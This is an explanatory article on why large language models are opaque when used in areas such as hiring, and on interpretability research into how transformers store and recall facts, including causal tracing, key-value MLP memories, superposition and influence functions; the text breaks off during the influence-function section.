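# The opacity of large language models in high-stakes use and the aims of transparency research

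## What it means for a language model to be opaque

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. A training process, not a person, sets the billions of numbers that govern this computation. The same program can summarise a report, answer a medical question or grade a document. Such a system is opaque when people cannot tell what it has learned or why it gave a particular output.

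Suppose a hospital uses a language model to screen applications for a nursing post. The screening software sends the model the job description, one résumé and an instruction to return a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter interviews everyone who scores above 70, and one applicant scores 62. An auditor who doubts that score needs to know what in the résumé lowered it, which might be little ward experience, a gap in employment or the applicant's name. She also needs to know whether the same things lower scores across thousands of other résumés, which version of the model and which instruction produced this score, and whether the recruiter opened the file. The hospital can supply the version, the instruction and the recruiter's log, but not a list of what raises and lowers the score, because no programmer wrote one.

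### From a résumé to a score

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every text the model processes. The numbers the model computes from a particular text are called activations.

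Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, wrote that models at the time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, sometimes more than a trillion, and had a number of parameters in the same range. Developers then usually adjust the weights again, using specialised examples or people's ratings of the model's answers. People choose the data and the procedure, but have to find out afterwards what the model learned from them.

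Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions: at the word "ward", say, it can bring in information from "six years" earlier in the sentence. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers have traced much factual recall to it. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, leave out a rescaling step and write layer $\ell$ as

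$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as the layer receives it and $h_\ell$ the stream as the layer passes it on. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software reads the 62 from the tokens that the model selects.

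Each attention and MLP component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus all of these outputs. Researchers can therefore examine what each component contributed. The sum alone does not explain why the model gave a particular answer, because what a late MLP layer adds depends on everything earlier layers have added.

People can recognise a meaning in some of what the components write, but that meaning is often spread across several numbers. A network's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore look for features, the properties of the input that a model represents internally, as directions in the space of activations. To measure how strongly a feature with direction $\phi$ is present, they multiply each entry of the activations $h$ by the matching entry of $\phi$ and add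 the products, which gives $\phi^\top h$. In a toy model with three numbers per vector, $\phi$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) might stand for "has worked on a ward". A résumé with activations (2, 5, 1) then gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, and one with activations (0, 5, 0) gives 0. The feature lies across the first and third entries, so someone who studied the entries one at a time would miss it. Real models have thousands of entries per vector and appear to represent more features than entries, which researchers call superposition.

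The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions best represent every concept, from a weak version, in which they best represent some. Simple classifiers can read many properties off a model's activations, and adding a direction to the activations can shift the model's behaviour as expected. Both findings support the weak version. Other studies have found representations that no single direction captures, and Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis only a useful approximation. An auditor who found a direction for employment gaps would have good evidence that the model registers them. To learn whether the score depends on that direction, she would have to change the activations and watch the score, and the model might also represent gaps in other places.

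### Secrecy, lack of expertise and the nature of learned systems

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity in machine learning to three sources. Firms and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the expertise to read them, and systems that learn from data work in ways that fit poorly with human reasoning. The hospital's screening tool may be opaque for all three reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

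Secrecy is the most familiar source of opacity. Liao and Wortman Vaughan observed that in 2023 companies offered most of the powerful models only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, or kept them in-house, and often withheld the make-up of the training data. The firm that sells the screening tool may know little more than the hospital does, because the firm that adapts a model often didn't train it. Companies defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that these concerns can also mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. They argue that much less secrecy is justifiable than people commonly assume once disclosure can come in stages or differ by audience. For example, an auditor under a duty of confidence could see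 information that is withheld from applicants.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, though the training data and the hospital's instruction may stay hidden. The applicant who scored 62 cannot run a neural network and gains nothing without an expert's help. The auditor gains white-box access, so she can compute every activation for every résumé and change any weight to see what happens. She still has no list of what raises and lowers the score. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and to govern it.

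What exactly does the auditor still lack? The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and inexpert users aside and asks what remains opaque to skilled people. She separates three things that they might know:

- functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs;
- structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm;
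- run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

A person can have any of these without the others. For the 62, run transparency requires a record of the model version, the instruction, the résumé as the software passed it on, and the random choices made in selecting tokens. Such records are especially important for language models because the same prompt can produce different outputs and, as Liao and Wortman Vaughan note, providers often update their models without publishing the details. Run transparency also covers the origin of the data. Creel's example is a score that predicts reoffending from prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the score will be skewed too, and no one can see this from the algorithm or the code.

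Complete logs would let the auditor reproduce the 62 exactly, and the published weights would let her follow each step of the calculation, but she would still lack functional transparency. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the network learns. Engineers know the training algorithm because they wrote it. With the weights and the input, they can predict a small network's output by tracing its calculation and still not know why it classifies as it does or how much each neuron contributed.

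Creel argues that checking every step of a long program could take longer than a human lifetime, and that a person who finished might still not understand how the steps together produce the result. She is answering the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had suggested that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down enough for a person to examine every step. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs at least about that many multiplications, so a person doing one per second would need more than 3,000 years to follow the production of a single token.

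### Who needs to know what

Researchers do not use the terms for remedies to opacity consistently. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven senses of "transparency" in research, including interpretability, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that some writers treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing while others separate them. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal states and computations. An explanation is an account that somebody receives, and *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) adopts a definition in which an explainable system gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear. Transparency is broader than either and means that a given person can get the information needed to judge a system or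 one of its decisions. That information may include test results, a description of the training data or the bare fact that a model was involved.

Interpretability research can succeed without helping the applicant if its findings stay in a technical report, and an explanation that does reach her can be wrong. Herrera distinguishes a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which its audience finds convincing. He warns that language models can produce plausible explanations that are not faithful. If the hospital's model adds "limited recent ward experience" to the score of 62, that phrase is further output from the same network and may or may not identify what affected the score.

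Liao and Wortman Vaughan argue that the right form of transparency depends on who needs it and why. A developer has to find faults and judge whether a model is ready for release, so she needs to test its capabilities broadly and, when a fault appears, understand something of its internals. The auditor of the hiring tool needs enough access to check the seller's account. She also needs evidence about whole populations of résumés, because she could learn little about the other scores from the reasons behind one.

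A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis has to decide whether to rely on it for a particular patient. Creel cites research suggesting that doctors distrust diagnostic systems that give no reasons, and don't use them even when the systems reduce error. Knowing which patients the system tends to misdiagnose, and what in this patient's record led to the suggestion, would help such a doctor much more than a general explanation of how transformers work.

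The applicant needs to know that a model was used, what counted against her, and how she can contest the result. Designers can easily overlook her because the recruiter is the one who uses the screening tool. Liao and Wortman Vaughan put people in her position in a separate category, "impacted groups", and link their need for transparency to their options for recourse.

### Where models advise and where they decide

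Employers use AI in hiring, though these surveys do not show how much of that AI consists of language models. More than half of the organisations surveyed by the Society for Human Resource Management used AI to recruit in 2025, according to CNN's *AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable* (2025). ICIMS (2026), which sells recruitment software, surveyed more than 400 US hiring leaders and practitioners and found that 69% of companies used AI in some capacity but only 18% used it broadly. Screening was the most common use, at 58%. Greenhouse, which also sells recruitment software, reports that 79% of hirers in the UK and Ireland use AI, typically to filter applications, according to TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*.

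These firms have a product to sell, and "AI" in their figures may mean a language model, an older scoring program or plain automation. In the ICIMS survey, 58% of hiring leaders were not clear about the difference between AI and automation. TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* reports Greenhouse's finding that 25% of employers had seen résumés with hidden text aimed at AI reviewers. This finding is more specific, but it is evidence of what applicants suspect and only indirectly of what employers use.

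Formally, hiring software mostly advises recruiters. ICIMS found that when a recruiter and the AI disagree, the recruiter's judgement prevails in 58% of organisations, which leaves 42% unaccounted for. Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026) cites a study in which 92% of 25 US recruiters said their systems did not automatically reject résumés on content, formatting or design. Automated screening in that study could instead include eligibility questions and tools that rank or score applicants.

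Twenty-five interviews are a small sample, and a ranking can decide an applicant's outcome without rejecting anyone. Greenhouse counted an average of 244 applications per opening in 2025, up from 116 in 2022, and its chief executive says that five in 100 applications lead to an interview. On those figures, about twelve people per opening are interviewed, and a recruiter who works down a ranked list may never open the application ranked 200th. Applicants rarely know that this has happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Resumes are Important. So Is Understanding Today's Hiring Systems* (2026) reports that the résumé-building company Enhancv surveyed 1,066 US job seekers in April 2026, and only 9.7% said that anyone had ever clearly told them AI played a role in evaluating them.

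There is less evidence for claims about clinics and lenders. Herrera lists clinical diagnostics among the fields in which organisations increasingly deploy language models, and he uses a refused loan applicant as his example of someone who needs reasons in order to challenge an outcome. He describes his paper as a conceptual and normative reflection, so neither remark measures how many hospitals or lenders use such models, or for what. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe experiments on explanation and reasoning in healthcare, which provide evidence about what models can do there but not about how much hospitals rely on them.

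The stakes of using a model depend as much on the task as on the sector. A doctor who corrects a letter drafted by a model still makes the judgement, but a model that sorts referrals by urgency largely determines who waits, even if a doctor signs the list. When a lender uses a model to summarise an applicant's documents, its staff still make the credit decision, but an omission in the summary can lead them to refuse the loan.

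## How a model stores and recalls a fact

When a language model processes an applicant's name, it draws on both the résumé and associations it learned in training, which are stored in its weights. An auditor who suspects that the name lowered a score needs to know about those associations. Researchers have mostly studied them in a simpler setting, using short prompts that name a person or thing and have the model complete a fact about it. For example, a model that has learned the fact completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the weights.

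Researchers split a fact such as "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German" into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). They can then interfere with the model's processing of the subject or the relation and measure how much the probability of "German" falls.

### From the name to the answer

In a transformer that generates text, each token position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model cannot yet use "Merkel" at "Angela", so the last token of the name is the first position where it can combine the whole name. It predicts the answer later, at the word "is", so information about Merkel has to move there from the end of her name, and only attention can move it.

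Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this movement in two openly available models, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and blocked attention from the final position to chosen words over several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by as much as 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and the damage came from earlier layers. From these and further experiments they drew up an account of recall in three stages:

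1. The early layers gather the name at its last token, where MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the residual stream.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the final position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final position picks out the attribute that fits the relation.

In the Merkel prompt, the vector at the end of her name might come to encode "German", "Berlin", "chancellor" and "physicist". The words "mother tongue" then help determine which of these reaches the final position.

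To see what the subject's vector contained, Geva and colleagues put it through the model's last step, which turns a vector into a probability for each token. In GPT-J, the vector for the American footballer Joe Montana gave high probabilities to "quarterback", "football" and "NFL". In the middle and upper layers of both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, close to half of the 50 most probable tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers set the output of early MLP layers at the subject's position to zero in GPT-2 XL, ten layers at a time, this share fell by about 88%. Setting the attention output to zero in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

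The evidence for the extraction stage is good but leaves a sizeable share of prompts unexplained. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the final position that favoured the right attribute above every other token. That attribute had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention selected it rather than just copying the vector's strongest content. MLP layers produced such an update in 31% of prompts, and in some prompts neither type of layer did.

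Attention weights also hold some of the facts. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens with the attribute. Geva and colleagues warn that projecting a vector or weight matrix onto the vocabulary only approximates what it encodes, especially in the early layers.

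### Keys and values in an MLP layer

How does an MLP layer add "German" at the end of Merkel's name? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the layer works like a table in which the lookup is approximate. An MLP layer contains two large matrices of weights, $K$ and $V$. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is

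$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the two matrices. Each row $k_i$ is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with the input. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input resembles the pattern. The function $f$ then adjusts this number, in many models by turning negative values into zero, and the layer adds the associated vector $v_i$, the value, in proportion to the result. A neuron in this layer corresponds to one key and its value. If some keys match the vector at the end of "Angela Merkel", their values can push the residual stream towards "German".

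The formula restates what the layer computes, so it applies with small changes to the MLP layers of any transformer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses it, while describing knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. Whether the keys match anything a person would recognise is an empirical question. The 2020 evidence on this comes from one model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles.

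That model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons and collected the 25 training passages that most strongly matched each one's key. Graduate students in language technology then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the passages often shared a final word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes. One neuron in the fifth layer responded both to passages that ended in the word "press", including several about pressing buttons in video games, and to passages about the news media.

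The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the word following the passage that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of neurons. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons did not pair a pattern with the word that followed it. A single input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer favoured was not the favourite of any individual neuron. The exceptions often involved very common words such as "the", or very short inputs. The layer therefore usually produced its prediction by combining many entries rather than retrieving a single one.

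### Why stored facts overlap

A memory with two facts shows what happens when one set of weights holds several associations. Let $k_1$ stand for Angela Merkel and $v_1$ for "German", and let $k_2$ stand for Emmanuel Macron and $v_2$ for "French". The matrix

$$W = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top$$

stores both. Multiplying $W$ by an input $x$ gives $(k_1 \cdot x)\,v_1 + (k_2 \cdot x)\,v_2$, which is the MLP formula without the function $f$. Now take $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each key has length 1, and their overlap is $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.6$. Looking up Merkel gives

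$$W k_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\,v_1 + (k_2 \cdot k_1)\,v_2 = v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$$

The memory returns "German" together with a weaker trace of "French". If the two values have length 1 and are at right angles, "German" scores 1 and "French" scores 0.6, so the right answer scores 0.4 higher.

Suppose someone adds François Hollande, also a French speaker, with the key (0.6, −0.8). This key also overlaps with Merkel's by 0.6, so looking up Merkel now gives $v_1 + 1.2\,v_2$, and the memory returns "French" even though Merkel's entry hasn't changed. The two overlaps together cause the error, and neither is large enough to cause it alone.

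Keys at right angles do not interfere with each other, but vectors of two numbers have room for only two such keys. With 1,600 numbers per vector, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.025, so a model can use far more than 1,600 directions if slight interference is acceptable. Superposition relies on this, and the interference does little harm as long as few of the overlapping features are present in the same text.

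Superposition helps explain why single neurons rarely stand for single facts. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, and a feature that lies along a general direction involves many neurons. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes earlier work that assigned facts to individual "knowledge neurons". It also reports a hypothesis that imprecise matching in MLP layers makes unrelated facts more likely to share keys. An auditor who saw one neuron respond to an applicant's name could not tell from that neuron alone which association the model was using.

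A network can also reduce interference by changing how it compares keys. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, study memories built like $W$, known as Hebbian memories, and measure how clearly the right value beats a competitor. For fact $i$ and a competing value $v_j$ this margin is

$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i \; s(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t \; s(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

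where $s$ measures the similarity of two keys. In the toy memory $s$ is the plain product, so with all three politicians the margin for Merkel is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the lookup fails. The MLP that Garcia and colleagues construct multiplies two readings of the input together, which approximately squares each overlap. An overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36, the margin becomes 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the memory answers "German" again. Large overlaps still cause trouble, but small ones almost vanish.

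### How many facts fit

A network needs a minimum amount of space to store facts, however it arranges them. There are $M^N$ possible tables that give each of $N$ subjects one of $M$ attributes, so a memory that can hold any of them needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits. If the attribute is one of 50,000 tokens, the minimum is about 15.6 bits per fact.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which the number of facts that trained models stored grew with model size at the fastest rate this limit allows. The growth rate does not determine how many bits each parameter holds. In one of those experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on artificial texts in which each fact appeared many times.

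At 2 bits per parameter, a fact of 15.6 bits takes about eight parameters. Under ideal conditions, the 247-million-parameter model with the "press" neuron could therefore store at most about 30 million such facts, though this limit does not show how many it actually learned. The model had only 65,536 MLP neurons, so storing one fact per neuron would fall short of the limit by a factor of almost 500. Efficient storage therefore has to spread facts across shared neurons.

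Ordinary training is less favourable. Jia and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which capacity rose in proportion to model size and approached a limit as the model made repeated passes over the data:

$$C = C^* - \alpha\, e^{-\beta \cdot \text{passes}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of facts learned, $C^*$ the limit, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The models were more likely to memorise facts that occurred often, and the study concluded that a model could hardly memorise every fact in a public database such as Wikidata through ordinary training. Merkel appears in many texts, but an applicant for a nursing post probably appears in few or none. Whatever the weights add at the applicant's name is therefore more likely to come from people with similar names than from facts about her.

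Dugan et al. and Garcia et al. studied what arrangement of weights lets trained networks store facts so efficiently by writing down the weights with a formula instead of training them. The 2025 construction turns each key into a short code and then expands the code into the desired value. It needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction to store the same number of facts. The 2026 version, which uses the squared overlaps, needs 10 to 104 times fewer than that earlier construction, and in theory its capacity grows at the best possible rate.

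A transformer may be unable to use a fact that one of its MLP layers stores. Attention slightly distorts the key by mixing in information from other words, and a memory with a tiny margin will then return the wrong value. Garcia and colleagues placed trained MLP layers of increasing size inside a small transformer. The layers could hold the whole set of facts at sizes well below those the transformer needed to answer reliably. Dugan and colleagues likewise found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP layer holds and how well a transformer can use them.

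These constructions show that compact, overlapping storage can work, and exactly how. They do not show that a commercial language model arranges its weights the same way, because the experiments used small transformer blocks and artificial recall tasks. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can take the form of a Hebbian memory over a set of examples. But their proof starts from inputs that the analyst supplies together with the layer's outputs, so it cannot reveal which facts a trained layer holds.

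### Tracing where the fact comes from

To find out which of a real model's internal states matter for a particular fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. The method compares three runs of the same prompt:

- in the clean run, the model processes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" normally, and the researchers save every activation;
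- in the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Angela Merkel" before the first layer, so that the model usually loses the answer;
- in the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. Restoring the state $h_i^{(\ell)}$, the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, gives a third probability. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

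$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose "German" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the researchers restore the vector at the end of "Merkel" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring that one vector recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

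Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. States just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected, but the importance of the subject's last token was a new finding. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

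A vector in the residual stream carries the contributions of all earlier layers, so restoring it does not show which component retrieves the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring vectors in higher layers kept most of its effect. This difference between layers did not appear when they fixed the attention outputs instead. The results suggest that the model needs the middle MLP layers to turn the subject's name into the fact.

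From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of those middle layers could store any given fact. They then changed individual facts by rewriting the weights of one layer, though later work has questioned whether a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored.

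Causal tracing measures activations, so any conclusion about which weights store a fact is an inference. Geva and colleagues blocked the movement of information instead of restoring states and, like Meng and colleagues, found that the subject's last token was important. But they found that much of the relevant knowledge came from earlier MLP layers and some of it from attention heads. The evidence for the token position is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular set of layers.

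### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several parts of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, each raised the score of the right answer, often along with the scores of many wrong ones. The right answer scored highest because more of these parts raised its score. This is less orderly than the lookup that the three-stage account suggests, in which the relation selects one attribute of the subject.

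A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, Chughtai and colleagues could estimate how much each attention head or MLP layer contributed directly to each token's logit. They also split a head's contribution by the words from which the head drew its information. They found four sources of support for the answer:

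- subject heads draw on the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the prompt asks for;
- relation heads draw on the relation and raise many attributes of the right type, whoever the subject is;
- mixed heads draw on both;
- MLP layers raise many attributes of the right type.

In the Merkel prompt, subject heads might add 2 points each to "German" and "Berlin", while relation heads add 1.5 points each to "German", "French" and "Spanish". "German" then has 3.5 points, "Berlin" 2 and the other languages 1.5. Neither group of heads identifies the answer alone. In the real model, the researchers saw subject heads contribute irrelevant attributes. For example, one head still raised the score for "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from.

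An auditor could easily misread such a head. If one component raised an attribute linked to an applicant's ethnicity, that would show that the model had made the association available, but other contributions might outweigh it before it affected the score. A weak contribution might also change the result if several others acted in the same direction.

The evidence for additive recall comes from several models but is uneven. Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of hand-written facts and counted the model as correct when the answer was among its top ten tokens. They checked GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia only briefly, and their preliminary results suggested that relation heads ignore the subject less completely in larger models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats additive recall as a refinement of the earlier account. It also notes that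 for some relations a simple linear transformation approximates the whole step from subject to attribute, and that earlier work had not established why this works for some relations and not others.

Newer experiments have found that models add up separate contributions when recalling facts that change over time. The right answer to "In 2010, the head of government of Germany was" depends on the date as well as the country. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports two routes by which the date affected the answer in four models with published weights. Along one route, the date changed what the model computed at the subject's last token. Along the other, information about the date went directly to the final position, where MLP layers favoured the answer that fitted the date. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and the two contributions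 added up.

### Differences between models

Most of the detailed work on recall used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, released between 2019 and 2023. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, asked whether the findings hold for newer model families. They tested 17 models and presented four in detail, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 facts that the model already completed correctly.

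In GPT-2 XL and Meta's Llama 3.2, restoring the early MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer, as Meng and colleagues would have predicted. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. The fourth model behaved like Qwen 2.5, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it offers little independent support.

In another of their tests, cutting early attention out of a restored run removed very little of the benefit, though it should have removed most of it if early attention is so important in Qwen. Choe and colleagues concluded that the test had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set the outputs of each component to zero, several layers at a time, and again found that early attention mattered more than the MLP layers. Their explanation is plausible, but the small effect could also mean that Qwen has another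 route to the same fact. The comparison also does not establish that architecture causes the difference between the model families, as they suggest, because the families differ in their training data too.

The order of the stages varies too. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the information that specifies which fact the model should look up from the fact itself. They asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 which continent Kenya is in and which continent China is in, then compared the model's activations at the end of the two questions. They removed the part of the difference that encoded the continent. Reversing what remained changed both the model's answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. Random changes of equal size, used as a control, did not have the same effect.

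This supports the idea that in Qwen a request guides retrieval before the answer has fully formed. In a related experiment, however, Google's Gemma showed a partly overlapping pattern in its middle layers, and in Llama, changing the request had no such effect over any sustained range of layers. Different models may separate finding a fact from using it, but an auditor could not assume that they do so in the same layers or order.

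Even a single model may be able to recall the same fact in more than one way. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) tested versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, it looked for a set of layers that was sufficient for recall and from which no layer could be dropped without harming recall. These sets often skipped layers in the middle, and most facts had at least one alternative set that also sufficed. An auditor who blocked one path from an applicant's name to an unwanted association would therefore still have to check whether the model could reach that association through other layers.

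## Why stored knowledge is hard to list, trace and correct

An auditor who doubts a record in a personnel database can print the whole table, look up who entered the record and when, find the entry that affected a decision, and correct it, because the database stores each item separately and logs changes. A language model stores overlapping associations across several layers, so the auditor needs an experiment or an estimate for each of these steps.

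### Listing what a model holds

No command prints everything a model has learned, so researchers ask it questions and record the answers. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as closed-book recall, because the model has to answer from its weights without consulting documents. The method finds only what someone thinks to ask about. Testing a thousand relations for each of a million people would take a billion prompts, and would still miss any association that isn't a fact about a named person. The auditor of the hiring tool might test names, ages and employment gaps, and never think to ask whether the model associates a particular sports club with unreliable workers.

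A model's answers are also hard to treat as records of stored facts. A database returns nothing when it has no record of a person, but a model continues whatever text it receives, so unless it has been trained to decline, it will complete a sentence about a nurse who doesn't exist. A single answer therefore doesn't show whether it came from a stored fact or a guess based on similar names. Prompting can also miss information that a model has stored. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks on early models in which crafted queries recovered long passages of training text that ordinary questions would probably not have revealed.

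With white-box access, the auditor could try to read the weights directly. Balogh (2026) tried this in *Darkness Visible* with the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. Balogh could name a role for 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, including one that detects paragraph boundaries and another that responds to currencies, dates and names. The other neurons, about 3,040, were too entangled to read one at a time. None of the 27 roles corresponds to a fact about the world, so even the readable neurons provided no entries for a list of the model's stored facts.

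### Tracing an output to its training text

A model's weights do not record which document each piece of knowledge came from. If the training data are available, researchers can look for the source of an output by searching the data for matching text or by estimating how much each training example affected the output.

OLMoTrace, a tool that Barez and colleagues describe, starts from each word of an output and finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training data. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. To search quickly, it uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons.

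A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model drew on it, because the model could have learned the same words or the same fact elsewhere. Barez and colleagues regard the tool as a way to find text that the model may have memorised, and note that matches explain little about translations or reasoning, where the model combines many sources. For the applicant's score of 62, a match would be useless, because those digits appear throughout any large collection of text. Finding no match is also weak evidence, since the relevant document may have used different words.

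When a developer withholds the training data, the auditor can't search it. She could try to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data included a particular document, but Zhang and colleagues report that the usual tests for this often do little better than guessing.

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. Let $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts example $z$. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Giving one example $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ leads to slightly different weights:

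$$\theta^*_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) \right]$$

Let $M$ be some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular score. The influence of $z_m$ on $M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}_M(z_m) = \left.\frac{dM(\theta^*_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla M(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*)$$

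Here $\theta^*$ denotes the original trained weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The factor on the right gives the example's direct effect on each weight. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how much the rest of the data limits that effect, and the factor on the left converts the change in weights into a change in the output.

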